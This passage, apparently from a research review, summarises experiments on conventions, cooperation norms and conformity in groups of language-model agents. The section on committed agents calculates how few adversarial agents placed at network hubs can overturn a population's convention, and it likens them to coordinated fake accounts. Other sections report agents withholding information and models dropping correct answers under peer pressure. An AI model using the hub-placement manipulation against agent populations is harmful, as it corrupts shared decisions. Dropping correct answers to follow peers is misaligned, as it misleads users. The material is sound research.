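- −*x*<sub>*k*</sub> is the loss. An agent with memory *k* adds a new encounter to it the next time it plays, and so leaves the group of agents with that memory.
- *x*<sub>*i*</sub> *x*<sub>*j*</sub> is the chance that an encounter brings together an agent with memory *i* and one with memory *j*.
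- *P*<sub>*k*</sub>(*i*, *j*) is the chance that the agent with memory *i* then has memory *k*. It comes straight from the stored probabilities.
- The double sum adds up every pairing that can produce memory *k*. It also counts agents whose memory looks the same after the encounter as before, which corrects the loss term.

At the start, for example, every agent has an empty memory. The share of empty memories falls at a rate of 1, because no encounter can produce an empty memory. If the model outputs each word half the time, each of the four possible one-encounter memories grows at a rate of 1/4.

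When all agents remember only the same single word and the model always repeats it, gains and losses are equal and nothing changes. The group has reached consensus in use. It then matters whether this consensus is stable, meaning that the group returns to it after a few agents depart from it.

The basin of attraction of a consensus is the set of starting points from which a group reaches it. For GPT-4o, both "White" and "African" are stable, so a group that started with everyone saying "White" would keep saying it. But a group with empty memories starts in the basin of "African" and converges on that word. For Llama 3.1, a consensus on "White" is unstable, so small deviations grow until the group has left it.

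The equation also explains why some large groups never agree. With Llama 3.1 and the words "less" and "more", consensus on either word is unstable, so the group keeps using both.

### How many committed agents it takes

A committed minority has to push the group from one basin into the other to overturn a convention. Flint Ashery and colleagues measured how many agents this takes in a 2025 experiment. They filled every agent's memory with successful matches on one letter, then introduced agents that always played the other. They counted the convention as overturned when 95% of recent encounters were matches on the new letter. For three of the four models, the group had to reach this threshold within 30 rounds.

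| Model | Agents in the group | Committed agents needed to overturn Q | Committed agents needed to overturn M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 1 (2%) | 6 (12.5%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 0 | 10 (42%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 11 (46%) | 16 (67%) |

Groups that started with no convention favoured M, and in three models M was also harder to overturn. The exception is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose groups had only a weak and uncertain initial preference for M. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q without any committed agents. Moving Llama 2 groups from M took 67% committed agents, which is a majority, so no minority could have done it in the time allowed.

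The human experiment's threshold of about 25% lies inside this range, but the range is so wide that this is weak evidence that models resemble people. The figures are also rough, because one agent is 4% of a group of 24 and the researchers ran each test only ten times, or three times for Llama 3. The Llama 3 agents also remembered three encounters instead of five. In models of human groups, a shorter memory lowers the critical mass, so this may partly explain why Llama 3's was only 2%.

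Flint Ashery and colleagues distinguish the width of a convention's basin (the range of starting points that lead to the convention) from its pull (how strongly it draws the group back). Once settled on M, with no committed agents present, Llama 3.1 agents occasionally tried Q but soon returned to M. Llama 3 agents never strayed from M under the same conditions, yet a single agent committed to Q was enough to briefly fill some agents' memories with successful matches on Q. A group that looks settled can therefore be easier to overturn than one whose agents occasionally deviate.

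The committed agents in these tests stayed until the end. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) removed theirs to see whether the change would last. They tested opinions instead of names. Each of 50 agents, running on Google's Gemma 3, saw which of two positions all the others currently supported and then chose one. In one demonstration, adding 35 agents that never changed their position (41% of the enlarged group) moved the group from "gender self-identification" to "biological sex classification", and it stayed there after the 35 were removed.

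When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect on the original 50. Renewable energy was the only stable consensus, so the group returned to it once the pressure ended. De Marzo and colleagues could predict the tipping points of nine models fairly well by measuring how strongly an agent tended to follow the majority and how biased it was towards one position.

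### Agents on networks

In all these experiments, an agent could meet or observe every other agent. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) gave agents fixed neighbours instead. They reused the stored probabilities for the same four models and eleven word pairs, and compared four patterns of contact in groups of 1,000 to 100,000 agents.

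- In a fully connected network, every agent can meet every other.
- In a regular network, every agent has exactly four neighbours, chosen at random.
- In an uneven network, each agent has at least four neighbours and the average is 8.6, but a few agents, called hubs, have dozens. With 10,000 agents, the largest hubs can have up to 100.
- In a nearly even network, hubs are much smaller and rarer, and the average is 4.8.

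Groups of GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4 agreed fastest in the fully connected network and slowest in the regular one. QwQ-32B groups of 10,000 took between 1.3 and 12.2 times as long with four neighbours each as in the fully connected network, depending on the word pair. With 16 neighbours each, most of the delay disappeared, and no word pair took more than 1.8 times as long. Llama 3.1 did not follow this pattern, and its groups agreed faster on sparse networks for some word pairs.

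Groups reach agreement more slowly when agents keep the same neighbours, because neighbours can settle on a word that conflicts with the rest of the population and keep confirming it to one another. Passaro and colleagues tested this on the uneven network by reshuffling the links before every encounter while keeping each agent's number of links the same. Agreement became 14% faster in the typical case and 45% faster in the ten slowest cases.

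The network rarely affected which word won. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word usually won in every condition. Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. In one, "she" beat "he" 95% of the time in fully connected groups of 1,000 and always won in larger ones. On the regular network, "he" won 71% of the time with 1,000 agents, 95% with 10,000 and 100% with 100,000. In the other, "tall" won at least 99.5% of the time in fully connected groups, while "short" won at least 94.5% of the time on the regular network. Luck would matter less in larger groups, so the growing lead of "he" indicates a real effect of the network.

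Restricting contact can also help a group to agree. Fully connected groups of 1,000 or more Llama 3.1 agents never settled on either "young" or "old", but groups on the regular and nearly even networks always did. When the researchers reshuffled the neighbours, the groups again failed to agree. With "more" and "less", 200 fully connected Llama 3.1 agents took an average of 188,700 rounds to agree, while the same number with four neighbours each took 87. For that pair, groups of 5,000 or more did not reach agreement even on the regular network.

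### Where the committed agents sit

Passaro and colleagues then measured critical masses in groups of 10,000. They started with everyone using one word and looked for the smallest share of committed agents that overturned it in at least half of 200 runs. On the uneven network, the median critical mass across all models, word pairs and directions of change was 3% with the committed agents at the hubs, 16% with them placed at random and 35% with them in the positions with the fewest links.

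The unrounded figure for hubs is 2.6%, so in a group of 10,000 an attacker would need 260 agents in the best-connected positions. The attacker would need 1,600 agents if they were placed at random, and 3,490 if they were in the least connected positions.

The number of links each agent has may explain this. In each encounter, the program picks a link at random and the agents at its two ends play, so an agent with 55 links plays about 13 times per round and one with four links plays about once. The network has about 43,200 links, or 86,400 link ends. The best-connected 2.5% of agents, 260 hubs with an average of 55 links each, have about 14,000 of these ends, or 16%. The 1,600 randomly placed agents also have about 16%, as do the 3,490 agents with four or five links each. So committed agents typically need about a sixth of all speaking turns, and placing them at hubs achieves this with the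 fewest agents.

On the nearly even network, where hubs have less of an advantage, the medians were 6%, 13% and 15%. The same calculation gives about 13% of turns for both random and least connected positions, so the match on the uneven network is probably not a coincidence.

The results varied widely around these medians. The mean for hubs was 9%, more than three times the median, because some conventions were very hard to overturn. In 27 cases, at least 95% of the population had to be committed. In others, no committed minority was needed, because Llama 3.1 groups that started on "her" or "short" switched to the other word by themselves, much as they had switched from Q to M.

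Passaro and colleagues also compared free contact with four fixed neighbours, this time placing the committed agents at random.

| Model | Overturning the strong word, free contact | Overturning the strong word, four neighbours | Overturning the weak word, free contact | Overturning the weak word, four neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.6% | 12.2% | 10.2% | 5.1% |
| Phi-4 | 28.8% | 12.8% | 26.2% | 10.2% |
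| QwQ-32B | 43.5% | 42.2% | 23.0% | 7.0% |
| Llama 3.1 | 23.7% | 30.7% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

Phi-4 groups were less than half as hard to overturn when each agent had four neighbours as with free contact. One likely reason is that chance spreads committed agents unevenly. If 12% of agents are committed, about 7% of the others have at least two committed neighbours. Those agents hear the new word in at least half of their encounters, whereas with free contact everyone hears it from committed agents only 12% of the time. However, Llama 3.1's strong words were harder to overturn with four neighbours, so tests with free contact do not always exaggerate how robust a convention is.

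An attacker of this kind only needs to add participants that keep repeating the same thing, as coordinated fake accounts do among people, and does not have to tamper with existing agents. An attacker would rarely face a population with only two possible words, however. A third word could let the group move from one convention to another indirectly, which might take fewer committed agents. A table of stored probabilities for two words cannot show whether this happens.

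### Memory and small networks

*Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2026) used a live model and ten letters. The researchers placed 16 agents, all running on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, on eight networks where each agent had three neighbours. Four networks were decentralised, with short paths between any two agents. The other four, which the researchers call centralised, had tighter clusters or longer paths. Agents remembered their last 2, 5 or 10 encounters. The researchers completed 432 runs of 1,600 encounters each.

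A group counted as settled when the number of letters in use stayed close to its final level, so settled groups often still used several letters. Memory had opposite effects on the two kinds of network.

| Network | Encounters to settle, memory of 2 | Encounters to settle, memory of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | 419 | 615 |
| Centralised | 926 | 190 |

Longer memory left more letters in use on both decentralised and centralised networks. In a decentralised network, agents with long memories hold on to old encounters that no longer reflect what their neighbours do. In a cluster, a long memory fills up with the letter used by the same few partners, so the cluster settles quickly, often on a different letter from the neighbouring cluster. Agents on centralised networks still matched in about nine out of ten encounters at the end, so checking only pairs would have overestimated how far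 the group agreed. Centola and Baronchelli's human players with fixed neighbours had similarly settled on different names in different regions.

Agents that bridged two parts of a network did worse than others on the same network because they kept encountering conflicting letters. This is compatible with the advantage of hubs in Passaro and colleagues' simulations, where hubs had more links than other agents and, when committed, did not need to match anyone. The bridging agents, like all the others on their network, had three links and were trying to match their partners.

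Mehdizadeh and Hilbert showed 240 of the agents' memories to two other models, which chose the same letter as Gemini about 95% of the time. This is only moderate evidence that groups of those models would behave like groups of Gemini agents, because a group can magnify small differences between individual choices, as the Llama 3.1 groups did with Q and M.

### Groups of different models

All these populations ran on a single model, but companies often combine a strong model with cheaper ones. In Minegishi and colleagues' mixed groups, the stronger model's label usually won. When two models from the same family had equal numbers of agents, the larger model's label won 67% of the time in both the GPT-5 and Google Gemma 4 families, 81% in Claude, and 83% in Alibaba's Qwen 3.5.

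The larger model's agents were not committed. They too began to hear and use the other label, but they gave up much less of their own. Minegishi and colleagues express each model's tendency to exaggerate the majority in its memory as a number *w*, its assertion strength. An agent with a *w* of zero says each label as often as the label appears in its memory. They then assign the group an energy

*E* = −½ Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *w*<sub>*k*</sub> *x*<sub>*k*</sub><sup>2</sup>

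where *x*<sub>*k*</sub> is the share of answers that use label *k*, and *w*<sub>*k*</sub> is the assertion strength of the model that started with it. The group tends to move towards lower energy, as a ball rolls downhill. For the three Gemma 4 models, *w* was 3.44, 3.19 and 2.52, from the largest to the smallest. With the labels equally common, the energy is about −0.51. It falls to −1.72 if everyone adopts the largest model's label, but only to −1.26 with the smallest model's. The largest model's label won 78% of these games.

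The researchers estimated *w* from the same games whose results it is meant to explain, so its match with the winners is weaker evidence than a correct prediction would be. They leave open whether anyone could measure *w* in advance, outside a group. They also let every agent meet every other, so nobody yet knows whether a weaker model at the hubs of a network could beat a stronger one elsewhere.

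## Cooperation norms among language models

An agent that follows a norm of cooperation gives up something it could have kept, whereas an agent in the naming game loses nothing by using the same name as everyone else. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) tested whether groups of agents would develop a norm of cooperation in a donor game, a standard way to study generosity between strangers. Newer models have long since replaced the three they used, but researchers still compare their own results with this experiment.

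### The donor game

Twelve agents start with 10 units each. In every round, a program pairs them at random and makes one the donor and the other the recipient. The donor decides how much to give up, and the recipient receives twice that amount. The roles then swap. No two agents meet twice, so nobody can repay a gift directly. The agents do not know that the game lasts 12 rounds.

If every donor gave everything, the average holding would rise from 10 to 15 in the first round and then double in each of the remaining 11 rounds, reaching 30,720. If nobody gave anything, the average would stay at 10. But in any single round, a donor does better by keeping its units.

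Generosity can still benefit the giver through indirect reciprocity, in which people help those who have helped others. Donors therefore need to know something about the recipient's past. Each donor saw what share of its holdings the recipient had given away in the previous round, what that recipient's partner had given in the round before, and so on, up to three rounds back.

The earlier rounds matter because a refusal is ambiguous. If Ann gave Bob nothing, she may be selfish, or she may have refused because Bob is selfish. If donors shun her in either case, they discourage people from refusing to help the selfish. In theoretical models where a reputation is either good or bad, all the norms that keep cooperation stable require donors to refuse recipients with a bad reputation and allow them to keep their own good reputation when they do.

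### Ten generations of strategies

Before the first round, each agent wrote a one-sentence strategy, which the program repeated to it at every decision. After the game, the six richest agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, wrote strategies of their own, and joined them for the next game. Vallinder and Hughes ran this process for ten generations, five times with each model.

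In a second version, donors could also spend units to take twice as many away from the recipient.

| Model | Change in average share donated, per generation (best run) | Encounters with punishment, when allowed | Effect of allowing punishment on final holdings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +4.35% | 0.06% | somewhat higher |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | +1.23% | 14.29% | much lower |
| GPT-4o | −1.65% | 1.65% | little change |

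Claude groups ended up richest and GPT-4o groups poorest, and the sample strategies diverged in the same way. One first-generation Claude agent planned to open by giving 40%, and one tenth-generation agent planned to open with 62%. The corresponding figures for GPT-4o were 20% and 6%. The later Claude strategy had also become very elaborate. It added an extra 7% for the last part of the game, although no agent could know when that was.

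Cooperation failed to develop in two of the five Claude runs. The first generations in those two runs gave 44% and 47% on average, compared with 50%, 53% and 54% in the successful runs. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a group needs a minimum of early generosity for cooperation to develop. Five runs are weak evidence for this, because even if early generosity had no effect, the two least generous runs would be the two that failed one time in ten.

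The benefit of punishment for Claude agents is uncertain. They punished in about one encounter in 1,700, so any benefit must have come mainly from the threat of punishment. Results also varied greatly between runs. Gemini agents punished so often that they destroyed much of what they had.

### Selection or rewriting

Donations could have risen because generous agents received more and so survived. In six generations of the best Claude run, survivors were increasingly generous compared with the agents they outlasted. This happened in two generations of the best GPT-4o run. But new Claude agents also tended to write more generous strategies than the ones they had read, while new GPT-4o agents tended to write less generous ones. If this tendency is strong enough, donations will rise or fall regardless of which agents survive.

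*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of drift in a different task. Twenty agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved arithmetic problems, and agents that went bankrupt were replaced by new ones with rewritten copies of successful agents' instructions. When the researchers fined agents for wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In a control with no payments, where they removed agents at random, accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%, although ten runs were too few to rule out chance. The donor game had no such control, so it cannot show how much of Claude's growing generosity came from the way agents treated one another.

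### When newer models cooperate

The ranking of developers did not hold in later work. OpenAI's GPT-4o had come last in the donor game, but the company's GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of the four models in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four games where cheating pays, telling each model to maximise its own points. When the games lasted a single round and had no added arrangements, the five newer models nearly always cheated, while GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the games. The study then added arrangements that make cooperation worthwhile even for selfish players.

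| Arrangement | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| None | 0.07 |
| New partners, with records of their past partners too | 0.23 |
| New partners, with their own records only | 0.32 |
| The same partner for many rounds | 0.59 |
| A third party that plays for those who delegate to it | 0.70 |
| Contracts that attach payments to actions | 0.80 |

Reputation, which the donor game relies on, helped cooperation least. The longer records did not help further, though shortening them had weakened cooperation among the 2024 Claude agents.

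Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, worked out when giving is rational in a donation game without a final round. A gift costs the donor *c* and brings the recipient *b*. Players alternate between the roles, and each values a payoff in the next round at *γ* times the same payoff now. If others help only those who have never refused, an agent that always gives can expect

−*c* + *γb* − *γ*<sup>2</sup>*c* + *γ*<sup>3</sup>*b* − … = (*γb* − *c*) / (1 − *γ*<sup>2</sup>)

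An agent that starts refusing to give and never resumes gets nothing in later rounds. Giving is therefore worthwhile if *γ* is at least *c*/*b*. For example, if a gift doubles in value, the next round must count at least half as much as the present one.

The argument fails if nobody else learns what a donor did. It also fails if the players know which round is last, because then nobody has a reason to give in that round, or in the one before it, and so on back to the start. Zhu and colleagues classify the 2024 donor game as one where players know the last round, but its agents did not know when it would end, so they could not have reasoned this way.

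In experiments with eight models, six never gave anything when donors' choices stayed private. When recipients could post a public comment on each donor, the models gave between 60% and 100% of the time. When the game had a known end, some models kept giving, but those specially trained in reasoning mostly went back to refusing, so they appear to have given only when it benefited them.

Selfishness does not explain every failure to cooperate. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), agents instructed to maximise the group's revenue sometimes withheld information from one another, even though sending it cost them nothing.

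### Sanctions and shared resources

People often sustain cooperation by paying to punish those who do not contribute. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave groups of seven language model agents the same option. Each agent received 20 tokens a round to keep or put into a common pool, and could join a group with sanctions or one without. In the group with sanctions, an agent could spend one token to give another member one token or to fine them three.

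Agents running on Llama 3.3 contributed 18.7 tokens on average, close to the 18.3 that people contributed in the human experiment the researchers copied. But people punished 1.66 times for every reward, while Llama 3.3 agents punished about once for every 17 rewards. No model punished more often than it rewarded. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, contributed only 5.4 tokens. The researchers blamed reasoning, but Tewolde and colleagues later found that newer models without reasoning also cheated. The prompt Tewolde and colleagues used told models to maximise their own points, while the prompt in the 2025 study set no goal, which may account for part of the difference.

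When agents do punish one another, it often fails to improve cooperation. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), the option to punish slightly lowered contributions, and agents that contributed more received more punishment. Bin Tareaf had found a similar fall in some models. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents discussed rules for their group. In 30 runs, they never proposed that members pay to punish one another, and they preferred penalties applied by an overseer or the simulation itself.

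Shared resources pose a similar problem, since each user gains by taking more but everyone loses if the resource runs out. In 2024, Piatti and colleagues built GovSim, a simulation of this problem. Most groups of language models in GovSim failed to preserve the resource, according to *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026).

GovSim's agents knew how their actions affected their payoffs. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) withheld this information in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, so agents fishing a lake had to learn from what happened. Agents could see how others were doing and learn from successful peers, and they could propose a rule in plain language and vote on it. The researchers removed these features in turn and measured how long groups lasted, up to a limit of 50 rounds. Groups with neither feature lasted 16 rounds on average, those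 with only peer learning lasted 18, and those with only voting lasted 27. Groups that started out selfish lasted 38 rounds with voting alone. Copying successful peers can spread overfishing, because whoever catches the most looks the most successful for a while.

Large anonymous groups did much worse than small ones in a study by Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. Three models wrote strategies as computer code, under instructions either to be selfish or to serve the group. A simulated population of 512 users then tended to copy whichever combination of model and instruction earned more. In a game with a shared resource, groups of four ended 91% of the way from the worst possible outcome to the best, while groups of 64 ended 15% of the way. In a public goods game, the figures were 65% and 4%.

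In small groups, chance sometimes brings together only cooperative agents, who do well and attract imitators. If half the population is cooperative, this happens in one in 16 groups of four, but almost never in groups of 64. The agents saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round, so they could not build reputations.

### Three tests for a norm

Whether any of these regularities are norms depends on the definition. Anagnou and Salge's behavioural definition requires members to maintain the regularity socially. To do so, members must be able to affect one another, have a stake in something, and be able to improve or damage that stake through reward or punishment.

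Anagnou and Salge also require that the regularity could have turned out differently. This rules out cases where social pressure always leads to the same outcome, which they call social scaffolding. Trading firms, for example, compete to react to prices first. A dedicated cable cut the round trip between Chicago and New York from 16 milliseconds to 13, and microwave links then cut it to 8.5. Each firm speeds up because of the others, but no market settles on a slower speed.

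The first test is whether behaviour becomes more alike across the group. The second is whether the regularity disappears once members can no longer affect what the others stand to gain or lose. A regularity that persists still counts if the same community once maintained it. The third test is whether repeated runs settle on different behaviour.

They do not apply the tests to the donor game, but the published results allow a rough attempt. The result on the first test is uncertain, because a rise in average donations does not show that agents became more alike. The closest evidence on the second is that cooperation among Claude agents weakened when donors saw a shorter record. The later experiment with public comments is a better test, since most models stopped giving without the comments, but it used different models. Claude agents do well on the third test, because three runs became cooperative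 and two did not. GPT-4o donations declined in all five runs, which looks more like social scaffolding. Giving among Claude agents is therefore a plausible norm, but nobody has shown that the agents' treatment of one another sustained it.

Anagnou and Salge count the naming game's convention as a norm, though it passes the third test only weakly because some names win so often. Above the population size at which the same name always wins, the convention fails that test and counts as social scaffolding instead.

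They are too generous in passing the naming game on the second test. They pass it because its agents earn points and can affect one another's points, but the test requires removing those features. Minegishi and colleagues' groups converged without any points, though with different models and prompts, so the original convention might have survived without them too.

### What a model could have at stake

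A model has no use for its points after the game. Anagnou and Salge say that an agent has a stake in something if it changes its behaviour when that thing is affected or threatened, whether or not it has feelings about it. A model told to maximise points can have a stake in them by this definition, as long as the instruction is in its prompt.

Selecting agents by score does not by itself give them a stake in the score. The agents in Pilgrim and colleagues' market never learned how they earned money, received no feedback and had no memory, yet the population still adapted. Agents in the donor game knew about their points, but the experimenters also discarded the poorer half of each generation. Generosity could have spread through this selection even if no agent had responded to a threat to its points.

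Models may also have stakes that nobody wrote into the prompt. Anagnou and Salge cite an experiment by Bito and colleagues in which models voted after hearing others argue for the opposite option. Five of six models yielded more often when the setting made dissent socially riskier, for instance when the ballot was named instead of secret. They behaved as if approval mattered to them, presumably because they had learned from text by people who care about approval.

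Other accounts define norms by more than behaviour. Sripada and Stich require an intrinsic motivation to follow and enforce the rule, and Tomasello emphasises shared intentionality, roughly the ability to act together as a "we". The cooperation experiments show little sign of either. When Tewolde and colleagues had a model classify the reasons agents wrote down, self-interest was among the most common and conformity to a social norm almost never appeared. Written reasons may not reveal what produced a choice, but these were consistent with what the agents did.

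Anagnou and Salge object that a definition built on human psychology lets researchers find norms only where machines happen to resemble people. That is a good reason to look at behaviour first, but motives still help predict how long a norm will last. Someone who thinks free-riding is wrong may keep giving when nobody is watching, whereas most of Zhu and colleagues' agents gave nothing once their choices were private.

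Outside the laboratory, interactions between agents may have no explicit payoffs. Anagnou and Salge give the example of a purchasing agent that is told to "get a good deal" but whose training also inclines it to help the supplier's agent. They propose testing what such agents treat as being at stake by running the same situation with and without explicit payoffs, and by comparing models before and after they are trained to follow instructions.

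## Opinion formation in groups of language models

In the naming game, any name works as well as another. Groups of models also discuss questions that have a right answer, and on these they can all agree on a wrong one. The risk of a shared mistake depends on how strongly agents follow one another and on whether they can check an answer themselves.

### How strongly agents follow a majority

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, measured how strongly a majority influences an agent's choice when nothing else can. Each group started evenly divided between two meaningless opinions, "k" and "z". At each step, a program picked one agent and showed it a list of all the others, described in the prompt as its friends, with the opinion each supported. The agent then chose which opinion to support. It had no memory and no instruction to agree with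 anyone.

For each model, the researchers ran a group of 50 agents 20 times, giving each agent about ten turns. Groups using Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo agreed every time, while those using GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did. Newer models have long since replaced all four.

To describe an agent's behaviour, the researchers defined the group's average opinion *m* as the number of agents supporting k minus the number supporting z, divided by the size of the group. It is 1 if everyone supports k, 0 if the group is evenly divided and −1 if everyone supports z. For nine of the ten models, the probability that an agent chose k was close to

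*P*(*m*) = ½[tanh(*βm*) + 1]

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The number *β* is the majority force. At zero, the agent in effect tosses a coin, and the higher *β* is, the more reliably the agent joins the majority.

Suppose 60 agents in a group of 100 support k, so that *m* is 0.2.

| Majority force *β* | Chance that the next agent chooses k | Effect on the 60% majority |
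|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55.0% | shrinks |
| 1 | 59.9% | shrinks very slowly |
| 2 | 69.0% | grows |

Each choice replaces the agent's previous opinion, so support for k moves towards the percentage in the middle column. When *m* is small, tanh(*βm*) is almost equal to *βm*, so a small majority grows only if *β* is greater than 1.

The growth stops when *m* equals tanh(*βm*). With a *β* of 2, it stops when about 98% of agents agree. In a group of 50, that leaves one dissenter on average, and chance soon brings the group to full agreement. In a group of 1,000, it leaves about 21, who will almost never all adopt the majority opinion at the same time. Full agreement within a reasonable time therefore requires a *β* of at least about (ln *N*)/2 for *N* agents, which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

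For most models, *β* also fell as the group grew. De Marzo and colleagues estimated the largest group that could agree as the size at which *β* dropped below this threshold. This limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's *β* was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest size they tested. The limit rose roughly exponentially with a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

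The researchers compared these limits with the maximum size of an informal human group, about 200 people. ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to* rightly urges caution about this comparison, because people coordinate through relationships, language and institutions, whereas these agents only read a list.

### Whether the size limit still exists

De Marzo and colleagues tested whether models stop following the majority in large groups because they misread long lists. They asked the models which of two letters was more common in a sequence. With 501 letters split almost equally between the two, GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 80% of the time and GPT-4o 76%, although GPT-3.5 Turbo was far worse than GPT-4o at following a majority. The researchers concluded that the social wording of the main prompt mattered.

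Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, reached the opposite conclusion by adding the total for each opinion to the social prompt. With these totals, GPT-4o's majority force no longer fell as the group grew. This test is more direct because the agent still had to make the same social choice. But it covered only GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model, and the DeepSeek model had shown no decline even without the totals.

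Itkin also tested newer models. Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 identified the majority perfectly at every group size, and DeepSeek's force stayed at about 1.9. Itkin counts all three as having no size limit, but for DeepSeek this is true only of a lasting majority. With a force of 1.9, about 97% of agents would end up on one side, but the stricter threshold for full agreement implies that groups of more than about 45 would rarely reach it.

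### Groups stuck with an opinion they do not favour

When the opinions mean something, agents usually prefer one of them. In their 2026 study of nine models and 100 pairs of opposing positions, De Marzo and colleagues added this bias to the formula as *h*:

*P*(*m*) = ½{tanh[*β*(*m* + *h*)] + 1}

Suppose *β* is 2 and *h* is 0.1. An agent facing an evenly divided group chooses the position it favours 60% of the time. If all the others hold the opposite position, it chooses its favoured position only 3% of the time, so a group that starts out unanimous for the disfavoured position will stay there for a very long time. For the group to move away from that position, *h* would have to be above about 0.27, a bias at which agents in an evenly divided group choose their favoured position about three times in four.

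Groups of Google's Gemma 3 agents could get stuck on the disfavoured opinion for more than 60% of the opinion pairs, and groups of ChatGPT agents for about 30%. The researchers tested these predictions by starting groups with 95% of agents on the disfavoured side, and the formula correctly predicted which groups stayed there and which recovered. An early majority, however it forms, can therefore matter more than what the agents would have chosen on their own.

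### Simulated arguments about established facts

In the experiments above, agents saw only which opinion each of the others supported. *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents* (Chuang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) let its agents exchange messages. Ten agents running on GPT-3.5 each played an invented person with an age, a job, political views and a starting opinion between −2 (strong disagreement) and 2 (strong agreement). At each of 100 steps, one agent wrote a tweet, and another read it and gave its own view. The 15 topics were all questions with a known answer, such as whether global warming is a conspiracy, and each came in two versions, one stating the truth and one denying it.

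Opinions started evenly spread, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.49. The table gives the final averages, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Instruction to agents | Claim is false | Claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.33 (0.60) | 0.52 (0.66) |
| More likely to believe what supports their views | −0.96 (0.87) | 0.56 (0.95) |
| Believe only what supports their views | −0.90 (1.24) | −0.10 (1.52) |

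Without an instruction, the agents' opinions moved closer together and towards the scientifically accepted view, even though some agents were playing people who rejected it. They moved much further when the accepted view meant rejecting a claim. If the effects of truth and wording add up, truth shifted the average by about 0.9 points and a general tendency to reject claims by 0.4.

The other two instructions were meant to imitate confirmation bias, the human tendency to discount evidence against one's own views. They kept opinions more varied, as in older mathematical models of divided populations. But an agent told to dismiss all contrary information has practically been told not to change its mind, so the result is weak evidence that language models become divided in the way people do.

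Work on newer models also suggests that much of the change in opinion comes from the model's own biases. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) fitted standard equations of opinion change to networks of agents. Adding a fixed bias for each model and topic improved the predictions more than any other component. Llama 3.1 agents hardly responded to their neighbours, while Qwen3 agents responded the most.

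### Giving up a correct answer

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched another in length, after several people secretly working with him had all given the same wrong answer. Participants repeated the wrong answer about a third of the time. Researchers have since adapted this test for language models.

Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, tested 23 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Each model answered a question alone, then again after reading responses that the researchers had scripted and attributed to other models. Besides MMLU, they used GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and SimpleQA, which asks for short facts without offering options. The table shows how often a model replaced a correct answer with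 the wrong one attributed to its peers.

| What the peers said | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One peer was wrong | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| Most were wrong, one was right | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| All four were wrong | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| All four were wrong and claimed to be certain | 18.6% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| All four were wrong and gave a short reason | 24.9% | 54.9% | 74.2% |

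Some of the abandoned answers were lucky guesses, which a model has little basis for keeping. To account for this, Hussain and Nielbo looked at answers that had stayed the same when one peer gave a wrong answer. When four peers gave wrong answers, 14.7% of these still changed on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA.

Models gave in most often when they could not check the answer. On SimpleQA, they abandoned 77.5% of correct answers that were numbers and 59.8% of those that were people's names. Larger models were no more resistant than smaller ones, but more accurate models were more resistant, at least on the multiple-choice tests.

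The results for very easy questions conflict. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), models almost never conformed on a disguised text version of Asch's task. When the prompt named the experiment, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B began to conform, sometimes writing the correct answer and then overriding it. Some apparent conformity may therefore be imitation of a famous study. However, *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) describes tests with images in which models were always right when alone but gave wrong answers when a group disagreed. They conformed more to "scientists" than to "kids".

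Current leading models can also conform to a majority. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested six, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model filled in the missing word in a sentence 100 times. It then chose repeatedly between pairs of words, first alone and then after reading that other participants had all picked the word it had chosen less often.

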